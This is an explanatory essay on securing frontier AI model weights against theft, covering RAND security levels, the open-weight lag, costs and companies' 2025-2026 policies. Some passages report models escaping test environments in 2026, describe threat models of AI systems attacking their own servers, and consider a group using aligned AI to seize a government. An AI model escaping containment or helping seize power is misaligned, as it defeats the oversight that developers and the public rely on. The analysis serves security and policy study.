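The reply is weaker for a state with plenty of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are in certain respects more strategically valuable than any single model, because they help build several generations of models. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suspects that attackers able to steal the weights have probably already taken many of the secrets. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the company made it, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could ask it about the company's methods.

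Weight security is still useful even if it can't keep a company's know-how secret. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework, a company that wants to protect its know-how must first protect its weights to a suitable level and then add further measures. At the top level, these include travel restrictions, bans on working on more than one of the most sensitive projects, and possibly living quarters on site. Their experts mostly agreed that strong protection requires such measures and that they would be costly, but disagreed on whether the benefits justify the cost. A company unwilling to go that far can still use SL5 to stop a state from running its current model, but a well-equipped state will probably learn the company's methods eventually.

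### Open-weight models are only months behind

The value of a stolen model also depends on what a state can download for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if an open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up.

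If these figures hold, a state that steals a model gets something it could have gotten for free within six months. Since SL5 takes years to build, it can look like an expensive way to delay attackers by a few months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI says that its figures leave out unreleased models and that open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months.

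Hacking ability matters more to a hostile state than average performance. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open model the institute tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a more recent estimate of the hacking lag, 6 to 7 months.

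A few months can matter a great deal. Defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards, and AISI describes this gap as preparation time. A state that steals a closed model deprives defenders of that time.

The better reply is that a state could steal models that a company hasn't released. Suppose open models catch up with a company's public models after five months, and a state needs two months to steal a model and get it running. If the state starts when the company releases the model, it will have the model three months before open models catch up, but that lead grows to nine months if it starts when the company first uses the model internally, six months before release. The gain could be larger if the company never releases the model and uses it to automate research.

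So the open-weight lag is a strong argument against paying for SL5 to protect an ordinary commercial model, but a much weaker one for the internal models the SL5 draft is written for. Nobody knows how large the lag will be by the time a site started today is ready, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' hacking ability.

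### Wrong designs and other uses for the money

Some early work will probably follow a bad specification. *Implications of the AI security gap*, another LessWrong article, notes that RAND wants strong limits on software suppliers, but that a complete list of the software researchers use at a frontier laboratory would probably be longer than the article. A company might spend years designing systems to meet such limits and then find that nobody can work under them.

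Thiergart and colleagues ask critics for evidence and say it may change their requirements. If encrypted links between distant sites turn out to withstand a state attack, a company that put all its training on one huge site may have given up cheaper locations unnecessarily. But a company that planned for several sites may be unable to train its largest model securely if those links turn out to be vulnerable.

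The risk that the specification is wrong is a good reason to delay the expensive items, but it makes pilots and other cheap experiments more valuable, because they reveal errors in the specification.

The money could also go to alignment research. If Ladish's guess that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget is anywhere near right, it would compete with almost everything else the company does. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage defines security doomers as people who think a determined state will always get through, or that stopping it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this view reasonable but thinks protection is sometimes worth the effort and that weights in particular are worth protecting.

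Whether the next dollar should go to security or alignment research depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, more alignment research achieves little, and the money is better spent protecting the model from people who would misuse it. In the intermediate case, preventing a catastrophe depends on alignment research, so a security project that draws away good researchers or slows their daily work could do more harm than a theft. If alignment is hard, research may not help in time, and security is useful mainly if the developer stops.

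A developer doesn't know whether alignment will prove easy or hard, so it makes sense to fund both alignment research and security. The two also need fairly different people, since few alignment researchers could design a tamper-resistant chip or a radio-shielded building. They conflict most where the skills overlap, for instance among engineers who run large training clusters. A company can reduce the conflict by paying for SL5 out of its product budget, though Ladish warns that heavy security spending puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that don't do the same. *AI Security Priorities* therefore calls for public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

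### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Strict security can make it harder for outsiders to notice that something is wrong. Computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes, "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. AISI worries about open weights, but it also says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to a model's weights.

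A company can keep its weights secret without hiding what the model does. It can publish test results, let vetted outsiders run experiments inside the secure site and protect employees who report problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from the second of their five security levels, but at the fourth they add reviews of what employees publish, which a company with something to hide could easily abuse. Protecting know-how therefore carries a greater risk of concealment than protecting weights.

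The developer itself could also misuse the model. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that even if a secret project succeeds in aligning its systems, the tiny group in charge could use them to take over the US government. This risk is greatest when alignment is easy, because the systems would do what the group told them to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a milder version, in which people depend on AI they can use only on companies' terms. But it adds that companies can't keep criminals away from a model once its weights are public.

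Security may make this concentration worse. Ladish argues for fewer AI projects because every additional company gives attackers another way in, and he thinks SL5 needs heavy government involvement. He is also quite worried about a government with exclusive control of such a powerful technology, and wants ways to hold it accountable.

Theft would be a poor remedy, because a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, leaving the public facing two secretive organisations instead of one. Theft also can't be undone, whereas a developer that has kept its weights can still share them later. Better remedies deal directly with who may use the model and for what. For example, a government that helps pay for the protection could insist on independent auditors, and a legislature could oversee the government's own use.

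Even so, this objection weakens the original hope more than the cost does. If strong security helped a small group seize power, the first row of the table would show a large loss even if the protection were free, so security wouldn't dominate doing nothing.

The same could happen with a developer that is simply reckless. SL5 might shield it from scrutiny and reassure governments that it can be trusted with its model. But two reckless organisations are usually worse than one, as the 27 and 47 per cent in the hard case illustrate. The objection is a good reason to make public help with security depend on the developer's safety work, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous model easy to steal.

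### Early steps that keep their value

Some early work would be useful even if most of these objections are right. *AI Security Priorities* lists several inexpensive candidates. Its experts ranked specifications for realistic test attacks second in cost-effectiveness, and threat models for AI systems that attack the computers they run on fifth. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. However, some of the paper's authors sell audits and test attacks.

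| Early step | Why it keeps its value | What could still waste it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and revising requirements | Costs little and shows which parts of the design are uncertain | No chip company or builder adopts them |
| An insider-threat programme | Protects know-how as well as weights | The company exempts its senior staff |
| Specifications for test attacks and audits | Let outsiders check a company that keeps secrets | The company suppresses bad results |
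| Threat models for AI systems attacking their own servers | Help contain a misaligned model even if no state is interested | Models change faster than the threat models |
| A small pilot site | Tests the draft and could hold an unusually dangerous model | What works for a finished model fails for training |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need their top levels of protection for know-how to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks. SL5 requires largely the same slow preparations, so a developer that later decides its methods matter more than its weights could still use much of its SL5 work.

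A full-scale shielded hall is a worse investment. The developer would have to fix its layout while the specification is still changing, and the hall wouldn't prevent researchers from talking about their work. Land and a power connection are safer purchases, because the developer can use them for an ordinary data centre if it never needs SL5.

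## Where AI developers stood by 2025

A developer that starts work on SL5 builds on the security it already has. Public information about that security comes in three forms that people often confuse: what a company has promised, what it says it has done, and what outsiders think it has achieved. A promise sets only a minimum, so a company may do more. It may also report a long list of measures that a skilled attacker could get past. The outside estimates are guesses by people who know the industry, though they can look like measurements because they use RAND's levels.

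### What five companies promised

Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table below covers five of them, based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Only Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. The levels for the other four come from comparing each promise with RAND's definitions.

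Anthropic's AI safety levels (ASL) are a separate scale from RAND's security levels (SL), so ASL-3 does not mean SL3. An ASL standard lists the protections against theft and misuse by customers that a model needs once it reaches a certain capability.

| Developer | Trigger | Attackers to stop | Nearest RAND level | State attackers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or do all the work of a junior remote researcher | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most staff | Between SL2 and SL3 | Only if they use broad, untargeted methods |
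| Anthropic, ASL-4 | Model could substantially help a state's weapons programme, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | State-level attackers | SL4 or higher, measures not yet specified | Yes, in principle |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Model could add severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | Professional opportunists | SL2 | No |
| Google DeepMind, faster research | Model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 | No |
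| Google DeepMind, automated research | Model could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Standard state operations | SL4 | Yes, but not top-priority operations |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Outsiders and insiders, not sorted by resources | None named | Not addressed separately |
| Meta | High or critical risk of enabling a catastrophic attack | Not sorted by resources | None named | Not addressed separately |
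| xAI | Applies generally | Motivated non-state attackers | About SL3 | No |

None of the five developers promised SL5. The SL5 draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research, yet Google DeepMind recommends only SL4 for a model that could replace its research teams. Anthropic's 2025 policy required only ASL-3 security for a model that could do a junior researcher's job. It required protection against states only for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress, and added that even ASL-4 might not be enough for that.

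Anthropic hadn't yet decided what ASL-4 would require. It promised to describe the measures before training or deploying a model that needed them. That commitment leaves enough time to write a standard but, if the lead times above are right, may leave far too little to build what the standard requires.

The promises also contain exceptions. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations. It may accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter. If the company couldn't protect a model adequately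 even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable. It expected to need such steps only rarely.

The developers also differ on when protection must be in place. Google DeepMind's levels apply while it is still developing a model. OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before deployment, and during development only for models at its top level, Critical. Read literally, OpenAI's rule leaves a gap for High models between the end of training and deployment, when a spy might already want the weights. However, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

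Meta's promise covered little of its work in 2025, because the company still published the weights of its main models. Only models whose weights Meta withheld would have needed protection.

### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

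ASL-3 makes this exclusion because it responds mainly to models that could help people with an ordinary science degree make weapons. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that such a model would add little to what a capable state can already do. That argument is fair for a state that wants a chemical weapon, but a state might steal the model for hacking or to speed up its own AI research.

Google DeepMind makes a similar argument for SL2. It says the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be a serious threat to its weights. But a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, and anyone could then download the model.

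Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders from its ASL-3 standard. It defines these as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The table puts ASL-3 below SL3 because this exclusion leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access.

Anthropic widened this exclusion by changing a footnote on 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision. According to its published version history, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company may have been clarifying a limit it had always assumed, or it may have weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether its security met the old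 wording.

### Checking Nevo's criticisms

Nevo argued in 2025 that the leading companies' public commitments showed no plan to secure their systems robustly. He gave two examples.

He pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He was referring to version 2.0 of its framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) published in February. The September version reworded the threshold but kept SL2, so his criticism still applied at the end of the year. But it doesn't cover the whole framework, because the September version recommends SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research.

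The framework also gives reasons for its low security levels. For models that greatly help with hacking, it says that well-resourced states might be interested, but predicts that automated defences and other adaptation will limit the damage from a theft. Higher security, it argues, would therefore probably hold back innovation too much to be justified. For models that speed up research, it predicts that most of the gain will come from whole systems of models built into a company's working methods, so stolen weights would be less useful on their own. This is a serious argument against heavy spending on weight security, but it is weaker if a thief can build a similar system around the weights, as a state with good engineers may be able to do.

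Google DeepMind later moved towards Nevo's position on misuse. It published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that this version raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's scale has no such level, but these attackers are roughly its OC3 class, which Nevo said SL2 would fail to stop. The new standard still does not cover attacks by states.

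His criticism of OpenAI went too far. He wrote that the company made no commitment to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But an appendix to the framework he cited lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models. They include:

- multifactor authentication and managed devices for employees
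- regular reviews of who has access
- approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
- staff on call at all hours to respond to incidents
- test attacks

These are concrete measures and processes, though many are ordinary practice at a large technology company.

Nevo has a better case on benchmarks. OpenAI says its practices align with general standards such as ISO 27001, but it doesn't name a RAND security level or say how capable an attacker those practices should stop. Two companies could follow the same list, and one might stop only opportunistic criminals while the other could stop a well-funded gang. The introduction to the appendix also describes the appendix's contents as illustrative, which is hard to reconcile with the words "will require".

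### What the companies say they have done

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One of them, which the company calls experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The version in place in May 2025 was "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to lower the limit over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights without being noticed.

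Anthropic's bandwidth limit is the same idea as the capped exit in the SL5 draft. Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limit was helping it prepare. So in 2025 at least one developer was doing a little early work towards the highest security levels, though it was promising much less than that.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs, and changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic says most of its measures follow established practice elsewhere.

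About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need for ASL-3. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the company in 2022, recalls that its whole security team then was two people working part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people.

Anthropic's list of remaining work includes reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some people or systems were exempt when the standard took effect. The company does not say how many. A few exemptions are normal in a large organisation, but an attacker would look for them.

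Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds several recognised certificates, some of which required audits. The certificates give customers good evidence that a company runs an orderly security programme, but they aren't designed to show whether a spy agency could get in.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and activated ASL-3 about 20 months later. Its engineers may have worked on ASL-3 for only part of that time, so the 20 months do not measure how long the work took. But a company that had publicly committed itself took well over a year to reach a standard that does not cover targeted state attacks and did not require new chips or shielded buildings.

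Anthropic also applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out the need. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it wanted to start learning from their faults. It noted that judging a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. This is a small-scale version of the argument for early investment, since Anthropic was planning about one model ahead and a developer that wants SL5 has to plan several years ahead.

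The other companies published less about what they had done. Google DeepMind says that specialists test Google's security infrastructure by trying to break in, and that its overall security may often exceed the recommended levels. OpenAI was reportedly developing some projects on offline systems by July 2025. Working offline is a strong measure, but it doesn't give the whole company a high security level, because an attacker can look for copies of the weights elsewhere.

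### What outsiders estimated

Ladish said in February 2024 that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. He called this an informed guess, based on his time at Anthropic and conversations with other specialists, and he expected companies to vary quite a bit.

Thiergart gave a similar assessment in May 2025. She thought most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and establishing themselves at SL3, a few very advanced ones might have started some SL4 work, and others were far behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She deals with the companies through the SL5 Task Force, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but nobody else can check her reasons.

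The two estimates are nearly the same, though they were made 15 months apart. Companies may have made little progress in that time, they may have improved a lot without moving up a level on the five-level scale, or Ladish may have been too generous in 2024. Both speakers also belong to the small group of people behind most of the other estimates. Their agreement makes SL2 to SL3 a reasonable range for most leading companies in 2025, but it doesn't show where any particular company stood.

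Thiergart's talk suggests that some developers were below SL2. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but RAND's SL2 measures require companies to keep weights only on servers.

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters in practice. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loosely organised group with no state backing, broke into the chip company Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving people. It used no zero-days and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Thiergart mentions an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which is widely seen as a leader in security. RAND would put both attacks at about OC3. Neither involved model weights, but they show that SL3 is a demanding goal even for rich and experienced companies.

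### Why there is no public measurement

One obstacle is that publishing a list of the systems that failed a test would show spies where to start. A company could publish only the overall result, but it would have little reason to do so if the result was poor.

Auditors also lack an agreed test. RAND didn't intend its benchmarks as one, and Google DeepMind says it follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* was still calling for protocols to audit AI companies' security. It ranked better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence second in importance, which suggests that companies often don't learn about incidents at their rivals.

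Testing protection against states is even harder. Ladish points out that companies normally hire specialists to try to break in, but state attackers are more skilled than the best of these teams. A state can also use methods that are illegal for a hired team, such as planting a spy among the employees or tampering with another company's software. He concludes that companies need a government's help to find out how secure they are.

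The number of known thefts is not a reliable measure of how many have occurred, since most state operations go undetected. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies, but this was a guess, as he gave no evidence about a particular case.

### Two reasons to spend too little

Nevo argues that companies left to themselves will invest less in security than their country needs, because most of the harm from a theft falls on other people and a company that invests alone falls behind its rivals.

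Ladish says Chinese hackers accessed many of the F-35 fighter's plans through less secure companies working on the project. A supplier breached this way may lose a contract, but the damage to its country's military position is far larger and doesn't appear in the supplier's accounts.

An example with invented figures shows how the two problems differ. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to spend $3 billion on protection that would certainly prevent theft. A company without protection expects to lose $5 billion of its own money to theft. If only one company invests, it also loses $4 billion in sales to the other, because security slows its work.

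| One company's choice | Its result if the rival protects | Its result if the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Loses $3 billion | Loses $7 billion |
| Doesn't protect | Loses $1 billion | Loses $5 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $2 billion better off without protection. The rival faces the same choice, so neither invests and each loses $5 billion. If both invested, each would lose only $3 billion. A binding agreement or a law that applied to both would solve this problem without a subsidy.

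Now suppose theft would cost each company only $2 billion, because most of the harm falls on other people. The companies would have no reason to agree to invest together, since that would leave both worse off than doing nothing. A government would have to pay part of the cost, require the protection or make companies liable for more of the harm. If theft would cost a company more than $7 billion, it should invest even if its rival doesn't. So in this example, agreements help only when a company's own loss is between $3 billion and $7 billion.

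The companies' documents show signs of the competitive problem. Google DeepMind repeatedly weighs security against the risk of slowing innovation, and says its recommended security levels will do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards depending on what its rivals do. These passages may describe a real difficulty, but they also suit a company that would rather not pay for security.

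### Theft also hurts profits

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their weights. A rival that got hold of a leading model could sell the same service without having paid to train the model, and business customers may leave a company that can't keep secrets. Nevo says companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and Ladish adds that most people who run companies don't want bad things to happen in the world.

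If these losses are large enough, the market will provide the security. Ladish thinks they may be enough to get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Companies' promises in 2025 broadly fit this view, covering many of the attackers who threaten ordinary businesses but mostly not those who threaten countries.

Developers' commercial motive to protect model weights is weakest against a patient intelligence service. A state that quietly uses a stolen model for hacking takes no customers from the developer, which may never discover the theft. The motive is stronger if the state passes the weights to its own companies, which could then compete with the developer. It could also grow as developers keep their best models for internal research. If such a model were stolen, its developer could lose the lead on which its future profits depend, and a company that expects this might pay for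 much better protection without being told to.

Even so, this motive may come too late for the slow parts of SL5, because a company would have to order them several years before it expects the profits they would protect.

### Changes in 2026

When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that putting ASL-3 into practice "did prove feasible" and that it had kept improving the safeguards since activating them. Anthropic was assessing a standard it wrote itself, but its account makes it harder for other companies to say that this kind of protection is impractical.

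The tests meant to trigger higher levels had become less useful. In the same month, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, and that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it liked. Under the 2025 policy, crossing that threshold would not have required better protection for the weights, because ASL-3 was already in place.

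Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, moves the safety levels to an appendix. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of the company's safety plans, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers. Another appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

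Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The competitive problem thus affected the company that had made the strictest of the promises described above. The new policy is more realistic about what a company will do in a race. Roadmaps and reports could show whether slow preparations are on schedule, but a roadmap is a weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

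OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what security a model at the Critical level would need. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for hacking in September. The company's security standard for such models therefore matters now, and outsiders can judge it only if OpenAI says which attackers the standard is meant to stop.

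OpenAI and Anthropic both announced security work in August 2026. OpenAI had already reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These steps followed incidents in which the companies' own models got out of test environments, so much of the work is probably about containing models. Some of it should also help against spies, since a spy and an escaping model have to get past many of the same barriers. But the number of engineers assigned to security doesn't show which attackers their work would stop.

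A common test for companies may be closer at SL3 than at higher levels. If developers adopt the SL3 standard that RAND presented at NIST's July 2026 workshop, an auditor could check several companies against the same requirements, which would replace the current guesses about which of them meet SL3. The results would reveal much less about protection against states. No talk on the workshop programme had SL4 in its title, although Google DeepMind recommended that level for automated research.
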